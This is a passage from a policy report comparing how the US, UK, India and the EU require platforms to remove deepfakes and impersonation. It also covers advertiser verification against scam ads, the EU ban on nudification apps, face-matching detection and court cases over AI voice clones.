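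Large social media services are supposed to use automated tools to find exact copies of material they removed under an official order. That provision does not mention material they removed after a private complaint, so the schoolgirl would have to report each copy. Anyone who disagrees with a platform's decision on a complaint can appeal to a government-appointed Grievance Appellate Committee within 30 days.

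A platform that breaks the rules loses its safe harbour, and courts can then hold it responsible for the post as they would the user. The rules set no fixed fine for a missed deadline, so the cost depends on how serious the underlying wrong is. It could be large for a fake that helped steal people's savings, but close to nothing for a mocking video that broke no law.

### The European Union: a notice that creates knowledge

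The Digital Services Act (DSA) covers a far wider range of content than the American and British 48-hour rules. *Article 16* requires platforms to provide a reporting system that is easy to use and open to "any individual or entity". A teacher can therefore report a fake picture of a pupil without anyone's permission, and a viewer can report a fake bulletin about a candidate.

A good notice includes an explanation of why the content is illegal, its exact location, the name and email address of the person reporting it, and a statement that they believe in good faith the notice is accurate and complete. People who report sexual material involving children can leave out their name and email address. The explanation is usually the hardest part for a victim, because the host's duty depends on it.

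A host that knows content is illegal must act "expeditiously" to keep its protection from liability under Article 6. Under Article 16, a notice gives the host that knowledge if a diligent company could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. A report identifying a nude deepfake of a schoolgirl easily meets this test, but a report that a political video is "misleading" probably does not, and the host can reject it with little legal risk.

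The DSA sets no fixed deadline. A host must handle notices in a "timely, diligent, non-arbitrary and objective manner", and what is timely depends on the content. Germany's Network Enforcement Act of 2017, which the DSA has replaced, gave large social networks 24 hours to remove manifestly unlawful posts. The DSA's flexibility lets a platform spend longer on a doubtful parody than on an obvious fraud, but a victim cannot point to the moment when the platform broke the law. Almost 12 hours for the Connolly bulletin, for example, might have been too slow just before an election.

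Article 16 does not require the host to look for copies, but a court can order it to. In a 2019 case about abuse of the Austrian politician Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek on Facebook, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a court may order a host to remove posts identical to one it has found unlawful, and posts that convey essentially the same message in slightly different words. A victim in the EU can therefore get a form of stay-down, but usually only by going to court.

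The DSA has the fullest appeals process of the four systems. The host must tell the person who reported the content what it decided. If it removes the content or restricts its visibility, Article 17 requires it to give the uploader specific reasons, including the law or term of service it relied on and whether it used automated tools. Under Article 20, either person can complain to the platform for free within six months, and the platform may not rely on software alone to decide the complaint.

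If that fails, Article 21 lets either of them take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. The user pays nothing or a nominal fee. The platform must take part in good faith and pay the body's fees if it loses, but the decision does not bind it. These bodies normally have 90 days to decide. That may suit a musician whose channel has lost a lawful song, but it is too slow for a fake that affects an election days away. Platforms with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in turnover are generally exempt from Articles 20 to 22, though they must still accept notices and give reasons.

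Under Article 22, national regulators can give trusted flagger status to organisations that have proven expertise and are independent of platforms, such as a helpline for victims of image abuse. Platforms must deal with notices from trusted flaggers first. Individuals cannot become trusted flaggers, so a victim benefits only if one of these organisations takes up the case.

Regulators can fine a company up to 6% of its global annual turnover, but they do not normally order the removal of a particular fake. The DSA (Council of the EU text) does not require governments to give their regulators the job of ruling on specific content. Penalties should take into account whether a company's failures are systematic or repeated. Users can complain to the regulator in the country where they used the service, and can also claim compensation under national procedures for losses caused by a breach of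 the DSA.

### Which fakes each system covers

All four systems cover intimate deepfakes, but they diverge on almost everything else.

| | US: TAKE IT DOWN Act | UK: Online Safety Act | India: IT Rules | EU: Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intimate deepfakes | 48 hours | 48 hours | 2 hours | Promptly, where sharing them is illegal |
| Scam advertisements | Not covered | Swiftly, as fraud; separate rules for paid advertisements on the largest services | 2 hours if the person imitated complains | Promptly, as fraud |
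| Cloned performances | Not covered | Not as infringement; possibly as fraud | Probably 2 hours if the track passes as the singer and the singer complains | Promptly, if the track infringes copyright, a performer's right or a personality right |
| Political fakes | Not covered | Swiftly, but only if the fake amounts to an offence | 2 hours if the person imitated complains; 3 hours on an official order | Promptly, but only if the fake breaks a law |

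The British entries follow from the offences that the Online Safety Act covers. Taylor Wessing's *Online Safety Act illegal and harmful content* lists fraud and financial services offences among the priority offences. HSF Kramer's *What is illegal content and what are the key duties* (2024) lists false-information offences, including disinformation operations backed by foreign states. A fake bulletin could therefore be illegal content if it came from a foreign intelligence service, but might not be if it came from a local prankster.

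European law on intimate deepfakes still varies by country. An EU directive on violence against women gives member states until June 2027 to criminalize publishing sexually explicit deepfakes that are likely to cause serious harm. Several countries, including Denmark and Germany, already have rules that victims can cite.

### Why a removal duty may need another law

The TAKE IT DOWN Act and India's two-hour rule define what a platform must remove. The DSA and the Online Safety Act mostly rely on other laws to define this, so a victim has to find a law that the fake breaks.

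The DSA defines illegal content broadly, as anything that violates EU law or a compatible law of a member state, whatever the subject. This includes civil wrongs as well as crimes. But this breadth does not help the victim of a humiliating fake that does not obviously break any particular law.

To report the bulletin effectively, Connolly had to give a legal reason. She could call it defamation, but a false report that a candidate has withdrawn does not clearly damage her reputation. She could rely on data protection law, since the video used her personal data inaccurately, but the platform would then have to consider exemptions for journalism, art and political expression. Election law might apply, depending on who made the video and why. Each argument is reasonable, but each requires legal examination, and under Article 16 a notice does not establish that a host knows content is illegal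 if the host would need that kind of examination to find out.

A likeness right makes the notice much simpler. Under the Danish bill, the platform could watch the clip to check whether it is realistic and imitates the person reporting it, who is the best witness on whether she consented. In France, Article 226-8 of the Criminal Code, which parliament extended to AI-generated content in 2024, already makes it an offence to share a fake of a person's image or words without consent unless the fake is obvious or labelled. A French candidate could cite that article in a report without having to show any damage to their reputation.

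Article 6 only shields a platform from liability. If the platform refuses to act and loses that protection, the victim still needs a national law that makes it liable. If the fake violates no right, the victim has nothing to sue for, however carelessly the platform handled the notice. A likeness right can provide the claim if national law applies it to people who knowingly help make a fake available, not only to the uploader.

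The same solution would not work in Britain without changes. Under section 59 of the UK's *Online Safety Act 2023*, content is illegal only if it amounts to a criminal offence. A Danish-style civil right would let a victim sue the uploader but would not make the clip illegal content, so the platform would have no duty under the Act to remove it. Passing off is also a civil claim, so it does not create such a duty either.

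Even if infringing a likeness right were a crime, the Online Safety Act might not cover it. Section 59 excludes offences that concern the infringement of intellectual property rights, unless they are on the Act's list of priority offences. If the UK Parliament followed the NO FAKES Act and called a likeness right intellectual property, it could accidentally exclude likeness fakes from the Online Safety Act. To avoid this, it would have to add the new crime to the priority list or define it as an offence against the person.

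Governments can also fill the gap by requiring platforms to remove fakes. India's government told platforms to remove impersonation when the person imitated complains, and Congress did much the same for intimate images. This is quicker than creating a new private right to one's likeness, and victims don't have to find a law to cite. It works best for intimate images, because the category is fairly clear and few people have a good reason to publish a fake without consent.

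For other kinds of impersonation, the harder questions are what counts as consent and how to treat satire, news and licensed replicas. India's two-hour rule does not define impersonation or exempt parody, so platform staff have to settle these questions case by case within two hours. A likeness statute can answer some of them in advance, as the Danish bill does with its exemption for satire. Courts can then refine the answers, and platforms can apply them to later reports.

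A platform can also remove a fake under its own terms of service, without relying on any law. In the EU, it must still give the uploader its reasons, and the person who reported the fake can complain if the platform refuses to remove it. But the platform can weaken its terms at any time, whereas a change in its policy does not take away a victim's legal rights.

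## What must companies do before anyone complains?

Removal deadlines start only when somebody reports a fake. By then a scam advertisement may have cost a reader their savings, and a whole school may have seen a fake nude. Some governments therefore require platforms to act earlier, by checking who buys advertisements, watching for particular faces or studying how their own products could cause harm. The EU has also banned AI tools that undress people without their consent, since 2 December 2026. Several companies also look for fakes voluntarily.

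### Checking who buys an advertisement

A platform sells its ads, so it can turn a scammer away before anyone sees the fake, but it loses money by doing so. Pulitzer Prize-winning Reuters reporting describes internal documents in which Meta projected that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion. Meta banned an advertiser only when its software was at least 95% certain of fraud. It charged other likely scammers higher prices, which meant fewer scam ads but more money from each. In one document, Meta estimated that it made $3.5 billion every six months from scam ads with "higher legal risk", such as those that falsely claim to represent a public figure or a brand. In another, it anticipated penalties of up to $1 billion.

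Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads, but he gave no corrected figure. Even if the true amount were half the $3.5 billion, Meta would still earn more from six months of such ads than the largest penalties it expected.

Advertiser verification makes buyers prove who they are before their ads run. Without it, according to a Reuters investigation republished by Carrier Management (2025), most buyers on Meta needed only a user account, which anyone can open with an email address and any name. A banned fraudster could sign up again. Verification forces a fraudster to use up a real or stolen identity on each account and gives the police a name to start from, though it does not detect deepfakes.

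Taiwan made verification compulsory for financial ads in 2023. When Meta was slow to comply, the government extended the rule to every advertiser. Platforms may check identities by digital signature, by the passwordless login standard FIDO or in person, according to the Taipei Times (2024). Audrey Tang, a former digital minister, adds that a platform that runs an unverified ad shares liability for the victim's losses. Winkler Partners' *Online Advertising Platforms’ Anti-Fraud Liability in Taiwan* explains that foreign platforms must also appoint a local legal representative, so the regulator has someone to serve papers on.

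Meta's staff wrote that regulators had threatened to fine it $180,000 for every unverified scam ad. They calculated that the fines would exceed Meta's profit in Taiwan, and the company complied. The fines Taiwan imposed in 2025 came to about $590,000, for four violations. The Taipei Times (2025) reports that in one case, 1,686 of 1,763 infractions were for missing information about advertisers, and the other 77 were for fake ads that Meta had failed to remove within 24 hours.

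### Singapore's lists of protected faces

Singapore also requires verification, but its police have gone further by telling Meta whom to protect from impersonation. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Issuance of Implementation Directive to Meta Under the Online Criminal Harms Act* (2025) describes an order of 24 September 2025 that gave Meta six days to act against Facebook ads, accounts and pages impersonating key government office holders.

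Scams using those people's faces declined, but the scammers switched to people whom the order did not cover. Singapore's police responded on 27 January 2026 with a new order requiring Meta to use facial recognition to protect other office holders and anyone the police consider at high risk of impersonation (Ministry of Home Affairs, *Issuance of Implementation Directive to Meta Under the Online Criminal Harms Act*, 2026). People who have filed a police report about being impersonated count as high risk, so a private person can qualify, but only after being impersonated. Meta also had until 30 June to extend the protection to notable Facebook users. If it disobeys without a reasonable excuse, a court can fine it up to S$1 million, plus up to S$100,000 for each day the offence continues after conviction.

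### How far did scam advertisements fall?

The published figures count different things. Singapore Law Watch carries the Singapore police's numbers, and the rest come from the Reuters reporting.

| Where | What was counted | Reported fall | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan and Singapore | Scam ads immediately after verification began | Up to 29% | Meta, in internal tests |
| Taiwan | Investment scam ads | 96% | Ministry of Digital Affairs |
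| Taiwan | Ads involving identity impersonation | 94% | Ministry of Digital Affairs |
| Singapore | Scam cases of all kinds on five designated services, 2024 to 2025 | 36.5% | Police |
| Worldwide | Users' reports of scam ads, over 18 months | 58% | Meta |

The 29% figure is the best guide to what verification achieves by itself, because it comes from a company that was resisting the measure and had little reason to exaggerate its benefits. Taiwan's much larger figures reflect a whole programme, including a government AI system that scans ads on Meta's platform and a portal where citizens can report them. They come from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, which was assessing its own policy. *Ministry of Digital Affairs Strengthens Efforts to Combat Fraud at the Source* also reports that Meta removed 10.9 million scam ads in Taiwan between March 2024 and mid-July 2026. The removals show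 that scammers kept trying, but they don't measure how many ads got through.

In Singapore, scam cases outside the five designated services also fell, by about 14% based on police totals, so part of the 36.5% drop probably reflects a general decline. The orders about protected faces can explain little of the drop, because the first came only in late September 2025.

None of these national figures shows a worldwide reduction. When Taiwan's rules blocked an advertiser, Meta's system showed the same ads more often to people in other countries, and according to a March 2025 document, the harm moved to those countries along with the revenue. A Reuters journalist who bought test scam ads wrote in the Taipei Times (2025) that Meta's system would not let him target Taiwan or Singapore but did let him target the US, Britain, the EU, India and Brazil.

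Meta's staff estimated that verifying every advertiser would cost about $2 billion and up to 4.8% of total revenue, and that the company could do it in any country within six weeks. Management chose to verify them all only where the law required it. Elsewhere the company tried to change how regulators saw the problem. Japanese officials were checking for scams by searching Meta's Ad Library, a public database of its ads. Staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese users searched for most, repeated those searches and deleted the scams that appeared. This removed real scams, but it also made the library look cleaner. Japan did not impose verification, and Meta added the tactic to a "general global playbook". Stone said the tactic was not misleading, since an ad deleted from the library also disappears from the platforms, and he denied that Meta had tried to stall regulation.

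Meta (2026) has since promised that verified advertisers will bring in 90% of its ad revenue by the end of 2026, up from 70%. According to The Record, the company says it is stopping short of 100% because verification works best as part of a "risk-based approach". It says the remaining 10% will come from low-risk businesses such as local ice cream shops. Based on 2025 revenue, that would be about $20 billion of unverified advertising, so much depends on whether Meta can distinguish low-risk businesses from impostors.

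### Platforms that must look for risks themselves

The Digital Services Act (DSA) adds a broader duty for platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Articles 34 and 35, they must identify the serious risks their services create and take reasonable measures against them. They must do this every year and before launching a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The Commission can enforce this duty without pointing to a victim or a particular fake, by examining whether the company understood its own system.

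On 3 December 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had breached the Digital Services Act. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) states that millions of scam ads had generated billions of views in the EU. In the Commission's view, Meta had not properly assessed known tactics, including the use of AI-generated public figures who appear to have profited from an investment, and had failed to detect fake accounts that posted such ads in bulk. The Commission's proposed remedies include advertiser verification, which EU law does not expressly require for every ad.

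According to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026), Meta "firmly" rejected the findings and said it had removed 159 million scam ads in the past year. Meta can still reply before the Commission decides. Based on Meta's 2025 revenue, the DSA's maximum fine would be more than $12 billion, far above the penalties Meta's staff expected in 2024.

The EU's new payment rules approach the same problem through liability. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed in November 2025 that a platform would have to compensate a bank for refunding a defrauded customer if the platform had left up fraudulent content that someone had reported to it. Advertisers of financial services would also have to show the largest platforms that they have permission to sell those services.

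In one internal analysis, Meta estimated that liability for scam losses in Europe and Britain could cost it up to $9.3 billion. But the EU's liability rule is narrower than Taiwan's. A platform is liable only if it was warned beforehand, and it compensates the bank rather than the victim. Banks must refund customers deceived by a fraudster posing as the bank, but someone who invested on the advice of a fake Martin Wolf generally gets a refund only if the bank neglected its own duties. The check on financial advertisers would probably help that person more.

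### Grok and its regulators

Grok was a different test of the risk-assessment duty, because X itself had added the feature that let users make millions of sexualised images around New Year.

On 8 January 2026, X limited image creation through Grok's account to paying users, who could still create images as before. On 14 January, X said it had stopped all users from using the account to edit pictures of real people into revealing clothes such as bikinis, and that it would block the generation of such pictures in countries where they are illegal. Reporters later found these measures incomplete. A company could have tested measures of this kind before launch.

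Regulators used whatever powers they had:

- India's IT ministry demanded on 2 January that X report within 72 hours on what it had done.
- Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok around 10 January and restored it within about three weeks, after X promised safeguards.
- Ofcom opened an investigation into X on 12 January. It later explained that the Online Safety Act did not let it investigate pictures that people made with the standalone Grok service.
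- California's attorney general sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter on 16 January.
- The European Commission opened its case on 26 January, to examine whether X had assessed and reduced the risks of deploying Grok's features in the EU.
- Data protection authorities in Britain and Ireland opened inquiries in February into the use of people's personal data, and French prosecutors searched X's Paris office.

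Only the two blocks cut off access immediately, but they also stopped every lawful use of Grok. An investigation can lead to more precise remedies, but opening one does not establish a breach, and these cases can take years. The Commission took more than two and a half years to move from opening its Meta case to issuing preliminary findings.

### The EU's ban on nudification tools

The EU also amended its AI Act in July 2026 to prohibit AI systems that make realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without explicit consent (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. It covers audio as well as pictures (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*), unlike the American TAKE IT DOWN Act. A separate clause covers child sexual abuse material.

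A provider breaks the law if its system is intended to produce such material. It also breaks the law if the system lacks adequate safeguards and the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that needs no major technical modification. This second test can cover a general chatbot, which Tennessee's "primary purpose" test probably does not. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of safeguards.

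Using a system is illegal only if the user's purpose is to make such material. The ban probably does not apply to a student who uses AI to make a fake nude from a female classmate's photograph, because the AI Act does not treat personal, non-professional use as "deployment". Criminal law may still apply.

Many of the Grok pictures might still be lawful under this ban. An edit counts as manipulation only if it increases the exposure of intimate parts, so editing a picture of a clothed woman to put her in a bikini is at best a borderline case. The Commission's draft guidelines on the ban are open for comment until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

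*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, with Benjamin Shultz, 2026) reports that nine of the ten largest nudification sites were still accessible from at least two EU countries on the day the ban took effect. The researchers uploaded a photorealistic AI-generated image of a woman to each site. Eight of the ten removed clothing and six undressed her completely without payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU Nudifier App Ban Takes Effect* (2026). The only safeguard was a checkbox where users confirmed that they had consent. Because the woman did not exist, the test produced no illegal picture, but a site with only a checkbox has no way to distinguish her from a real person.

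The ten sites drew over 38 million visits in October, including more than six million from the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One site governed by Estonian law appeared to have closed. The Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they prevent the spread of such tools. Austria had not named an authority to enforce the ban, according to a press release from the Austrian Green party (Grüne, 2026).

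The ban has applied for only one day, which is too short a time to judge it, but its penalty rules are weak against small companies. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but for small and medium-sized companies it is whichever is lower. A site with sales of €2 million a year therefore risks a fine of at most €140,000.

Small sites are also outside the DSA's risk-assessment duty. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They linked 46 women, about one in six of the female members, and four men to deepfake pornography. This measure is broad, as live manipulated images existed for only eight members, all women. Another 22 members appeared on "gateway" pages, which put a link to a nudification app beside a politician's biography or portrait,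 and many of the other results were only traces in search listings. The gateway pages matter for the ban because they advertise the tool without supplying it. *Targeted and Ignored* recommends that the EU cover them and impose duties on app stores, payment companies, web hosts and domain registrars, whose services even an offshore site needs.

### Labels for deepfakes

Article 50 of the AI Act requires two kinds of label. Companies that provide generative AI must mark its output in a form that software can detect. This duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026 and to older ones since 2 December. Since 2 August, anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must also tell the audience that it is artificial. For evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works, a disclosure that does not spoil the work is enough. The maximum fine for breaking either duty is €15 million or 3%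 of turnover, with the same concession for small companies.

The visible label helps mainly with honest makers, such as an advertiser using a licensed replica. A scammer will not add one, and a prankster acting privately does not have to. The hidden mark is more useful against impersonation because the software adds it whatever the user intends, and a platform can check for it automatically. But a missing mark is no evidence that a clip is genuine, since re-encoding a file or filming a screen can destroy some marks, and someone running a downloaded model on their own computer may be able to switch the marking off.

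### Recognising a face or a voice

Some companies instead look for the face of the person being impersonated. Meta began testing facial recognition against celebrity scams in 2024. When its systems flag a possible scam ad that shows a public figure, they compare the face in the ad with the figure's Facebook and Instagram profile pictures. If the faces match and Meta confirms the scam, it blocks the ad. Meta says it deletes the facial data after this single comparison. In tests, the technique more than doubled the volume of scam ads that Meta detected and removed, according to PPC Land.

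YouTube opened its likeness detection tool to creators in its partner programme in October 2025. A creator supplies an identity document and a short video selfie, and YouTube searches new uploads for the same face. The creator reviews the matches and decides whether to ask for removal. YouTube then applies its own privacy rules to the request, so a match does not guarantee removal.

OpenAI designed its Sora video app, launched in September 2025, to get people's consent before generating videos of them. Users who wanted to appear in videos recorded their face and voice, chose who could use the replica and could withdraw permission later. But users could depict dead people without anyone's consent. After crude videos of Martin Luther King Jr. spread, OpenAI paused depictions of him at his estate's request. Such controls also bind only the company that adopts them, so a user refused by one generator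 can try another.

Face-matching software finds a face in an image and adjusts it to a standard position. A neural network then turns the face into a list of several hundred numbers, called an embedding or template. Developers train the network to produce similar lists for pictures of the same person and dissimilar lists for pictures of different people. The software scores the similarity of two lists, often by the cosine of the angle between them, and reports a match if the score exceeds a chosen threshold. Voice matching does the same with a few seconds of speech. Because these methods compare faces or voices, they can find a new fake that nobody has reported, unlike fingerprint matching after a notice, which compares files.

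Raising the match threshold flags fewer strangers but misses more fakes. On a large platform, even a low error rate produces many false matches. Suppose a platform checks one million uploaded faces a day against 10,000 enrolled people, and the software wrongly matches one pair of strangers in a million. It would make ten billion comparisons and about 10,000 false matches a day. Meta reduces this problem by checking only ads that already look suspicious. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found that many algorithms wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces.

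Voices are harder to match than faces because background music, compression and short clips degrade the comparison, and people's voices change with illness, age and singing. A good clone should score highly, since its maker built it to resemble the target, but so will a genuine recording. The same is true of faces, and YouTube warned creators that the tool might show them their own real videos. A match establishes at most who appears in a clip, not whether the clip is fake, whether the person agreed to it, or whether it is satire.

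The method also needs sensitive data from people who never asked for protection. To check whether an ad shows Martin Wolf, the software has to analyse the face in the ad, whoever it belongs to. EU data protection law generally forbids processing biometric data to identify people without their explicit consent or another specific legal ground, and Illinois requires companies to get written consent before collecting a face scan or voiceprint. Meta therefore asked public figures in the EU and the UK to opt in, while it enrolled many elsewhere automatically and let them opt out. A celebrity whom scammers already imitate gives up little by giving Meta a template, but a teenager who fears a fake nude would have to give her face to every platform where a classmate might post one.

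## What happens when victims sue?

Victims can still sue over a fake that gets past a platform's checks. Courts in New York, Beijing, Berlin, Tokyo and Delhi have all accepted that a likeness right can cover an AI copy. Getting money has proved much harder. One of the larger awards, from a Beijing court, was only 250,000 yuan, or about $35,000.

### Two voice actors against Lovo

Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, voice-over actors in New York, sold recordings on the freelance site Fiverr to buyers who used screen names. Lehrman's buyer paid $1,200 in 2020 and promised that the recordings were only for internal academic research. Sage's buyer paid $400 for what he called test scripts for radio advertisements. According to the actors' complaint, both buyers worked for Lovo, a company that sold text-to-speech software, and one was its co-founder. The actors learned of the copies when they heard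 a podcast narrator who sounded just like Lehrman. Lovo was selling that voice to subscribers as "Kyle Snow", and a copy of Sage's as "Sally Coleman".

Their lawyers wrote to Lovo in August 2023. Lovo replied that it had permission, that the two voices hardly sold, and that it had removed them anyway. The actors say the voices stayed on sale. They sued on 16 May 2024 and proposed a class action for everyone whose voice Lovo had used without permission.

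Almost 14 months later, Judge J. Paul Oetken (2025), in *Opinion and Order*, let the main state-law claims proceed and dismissed most of the federal ones. He decided only whether the claims could succeed if the alleged facts were true, not whether Lovo had done anything wrong. The copyright claim over the clones failed because federal law lets anyone imitate the sounds in a recording without copying the recording itself, and the clones spoke new words. One surviving federal claim concerned a genuine clip of Sage that Lovo had used in a pitch to investors.

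The actors did better with New York's privacy statute of 1903, which now covers voices as well as names and pictures. Lovo pointed out that the legislature had expressly protected dead performers against digital replicas in 2021, and argued that it must have meant to exclude the living. Oetken disagreed. New York's highest court had already held in 2018, in Lindsay Lohan's suit against a video game company, that a computer-generated image can count as a "portrait", so the legislature had no need to mention the living. He also held that Lovo could not escape liability by giving the clones invented names.

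The ruling may help other victims most on time limits. A claim under the statute normally expires one year after first publication, and Lovo had published the clones well before May 2023. But its software kept producing new clips in the same voices, and Oetken accepted that this could restart the one-year period. On that reasoning, a person can sue over a clone that has been on sale for years, but the victim of a single old video may be too late to sue.

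The actors never got to test these claims at trial. They rewrote their complaint, and Lovo moved to dismiss the revised copyright claim about AI training, according to the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World. The company filed for liquidation on 27 May 2026, before the judge could hear that motion. After two years, the actors had won the main legal argument but received no compensation. Lovo's *Notice of Bankruptcy* (2026) explains that the bankruptcy filing halts lawsuits against the company and enforcement of any earlier judgment.

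### Judgments in Beijing, Berlin and Tokyo

The Beijing case also began with a reused recording. Yin, a professional voice artist, had made recordings for a media company, which passed the audio to a software developer. The developer used it to build a text-to-speech product, which another company added to its dubbing app. Yin heard the voice in strangers' short videos, traced it to the app and sued five companies for 600,000 yuan.

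The Beijing Internet Court ruled on 23 April 2024 that China's Civil Code protects an AI voice if the public, or the relevant part of it, can recognise a real person from the voice's timbre, intonation and pronunciation. According to WIPO, the media company and the developer had to pay 250,000 yuan between them, while the developer and the app company had to apologise. The app company owed no damages because it had bought the product at a reasonable price and had good reason to think Yin had agreed. The companies had already withdrawn their products, so the court did not need to order them to stop. The judgment has taken effect, according to the law firm Marks & Clerk.

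In Germany, a YouTuber with 190,000 subscribers used an AI voice for two videos that mocked the government. Viewers recognised it as the German dubbing voice of Bruce Willis, which belongs to the actor Manfred Lehmann, and some named him in the comments. Lehmann's lawyer sent a warning letter on 28 September 2023. Within about five weeks the YouTuber had promised in writing to stop, but he refused to pay, so Lehmann sued only for money. The judgment orders only payment, although the law firm Härting writes that the court also ordered the YouTuber to stop.

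LG Berlin II (2025), one of Berlin's two regional courts, awarded Lehmann €4,000 on 20 August 2025, plus €1,155.80 for his lawyer's letters. It treated a voice clone the same as a human impression, and ruled for Lehmann because many viewers might think he had agreed to lend his voice. The YouTuber argued that his videos were satire, but the court found that he was using a famous voice to attract viewers to his online shop, which sold "woke zero" T-shirts, and was not satirising Lehmann or Willis. It added that he could criticise the government just as well without the voice. The court accepted €2,000 per video because Lehmann's agent testified that his client's fees for video advertising start at about €1,800.

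The YouTuber also said that he had bought the voice from an AI provider. The same argument had spared the app company in Beijing from damages, but it did not help him, because nothing suggested that Lehmann had given the provider permission. The court based the €4,000 award on unjust enrichment, which requires people to pay for a benefit they took without legal grounds, even if innocently. This makes the German claim easier to bring against ordinary users of cloning software, though the amount still depends on the voice's market price.

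Kenjiro Tsuda, a well-known Japanese anime voice actor, sued TikTok's operator to remove more than 180 videos that used a clone of his voice. The account behind them had over 200,000 followers. The Tokyo Ticker (2026), in *Your voice is not a genre*, reports that he lost on 30 September 2026 because the account and the videos had already disappeared. But the Tokyo District Court said that the right of publicity can protect a voice. A justice ministry panel had reached the same view in August, when no Japanese court had yet done so. The court did not decide whether the videos had infringed Tsuda's rights, so the next claimant can cite the principle but will have no example of how to apply it.

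### Delhi's orders against unknown people

The Delhi High Court acts much faster. In September 2023 it granted the actor Anil Kapoor an interim order that covered AI copies of his face and voice, and it has since made many similar orders. India has no likeness statute, so claimants rely on personality rights that judges derive from privacy and dignity, and usually add a claim for passing off. The law firm King Stubb & Kasiva notes that the protection extends to gestures, mannerisms and ways of delivering dialogue.

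The claimant files a commercial suit and at the same time asks for an interim injunction, which the judge can grant without hearing the other side. One defendant is usually "John Doe", or its Indian equivalent "Ashok Kumar", a placeholder for people the claimant can't identify. The claimant also names platforms, mainly so that the court can instruct them. In one Delhi High Court case from 2025, the judge sent no summons to 26 of at least 33 defendants, because they had been named only to carry out the court's directions. Once they handed over the account holders' basic details, the claimant could start naming the people responsible.

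Courts can issue these orders within weeks. Hogan Lovells' *Akira Nandan v. Sambhawaami Studios LLP & Ors* describes an order of 23 January 2026 over an AI-generated film. The court had registered the suit that same year, so Nandan, the son of the actor and politician Pawan Kalyan, waited at most 23 days. The court decided that even someone who is not a celebrity can qualify for protection with a "noticeable presence" in entertainment.

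Other claimants include the actor Vivek Oberoi, according to BananaIP's *AI, Identity & Injunctions*, and several religious figures. The yoga teacher Swami Ramdev won an order requiring platforms to remove or block the web addresses listed in his complaint, according to Maheshwari & Co.'s *Delhi High Court reinforces the growing importance of personality rights*. The Delhi High Court (2026) heard a similar suit by the spiritual leader Aniruddha Joshi. The preacher Aniruddhacharya won an order that also covers "unauthorised meme-style content", according to Sourav's *Delhi HC Grants Ex Parte Injunction* (2026). Business figures have also sued, including the finance influencer Ankur Warikoo (Delhi High Court, 2025) and Aman Gupta, a judge on the television show Shark Tank India (LiveLaw, *Delhi High Court Protects Entrepreneur Aman Gupta's Personality Rights*, 2026).

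These orders are good at removing a known set of links, which is often what the claimant most wants. But they are interim and do not award damages. An order that lists addresses also does not automatically cover a copy at a new address, so the claimant may have to keep sending the platforms new links.

### Suits against tool providers

Lovo and the Beijing developer each built a clone from recordings of one person. It is less clear what a company owes when its general-purpose software can imitate almost anyone. The main test is now a class action against Suno, which generates songs from text descriptions. The country singer Jason Isbell and three other musicians filed it in Massachusetts on 31 August 2026. ArtistDirect's *Jason Isbell Leads Class-Action Lawsuit Against AI Music Generator Suno* (2026) reports that they rely on the right of publicity, not copyright. The musicians allege that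 users can type in an artist's name and get "sonic variants" of the artist's music.

Suno answers that the user, not the company, writes the prompt, that its system replaces artists' names with descriptions of genre, and that nobody owns a style. If the replacement works as Suno describes, the songs should resemble a genre more than a particular singer, and listeners could help to test whether they do. The musicians also object to Suno's newest model, which the company says it trained only on licensed music. Even if that is true, a licence for a recording does not necessarily include the singer's consent to an imitation, just as Topshop's licence from a photographer did not include Rihanna's consent.

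Houghton (2026), in *16 Artists Join Suno Class Action As Judge Denies Dismissal*, reports that The Chicks and 15 other acts have joined the class action against Suno. The judge denied Suno's motion to dismiss on 25 November because the musicians had filed a new complaint the day before, replacing the one Suno wanted dismissed. The ruling is a limited win for the musicians, since Suno can move to dismiss the new complaint.

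Elvis Presley's estate and the owners of his music rights sued Suno in California on 6 November 2026, according to Henderson (2026), in *Elvis Presley estate shakes up licensing, copyright lawsuit against AI music generator*. They allege copyright infringement and misuse of his name, image and likeness. They rely on Tennessee's ELVIS Act, according to So (2026), in *Elvis Presley Enterprises claims Suno violated Tennessee's ELVIS Act*. In that suit and a separate one by Eminem's rights owners, the plaintiffs demand hundreds of millions of dollars in statutory damages, according to Law360's *Suno Accused Of 'Breathtaking' Elvis, Eminem IP Infringement*. Most of that money would presumably have to come from the copyright claims, since the ELVIS Act offers actual damages and profits, not fixed sums.

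Suno may not meet the ELVIS Act's "primary purpose" test for tools, since most people probably use it for songs that don't imitate a particular person. The estate may do better if it can show that Suno itself makes Presley's voice available to the public.

No court appears to have ruled on the merits of an ELVIS Act claim by early December 2026. The first prominent suit under the act does not involve AI. Johnny Cash's estate sued Coca-Cola over a human singer in a college football advertisement, according to Complete Music Update. Coca-Cola filed its answer on 8 May 2026, nearly six months into the lawsuit, American Songwriter reports. The company admits that the voice is not Cash's but denies hiring a sound-alike, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Coca-Cola denies Johnny Cash 'sound-alike' claim, disputes infringement in estate lawsuit*. The admission does not end the case, because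 the act also covers simulated voices.

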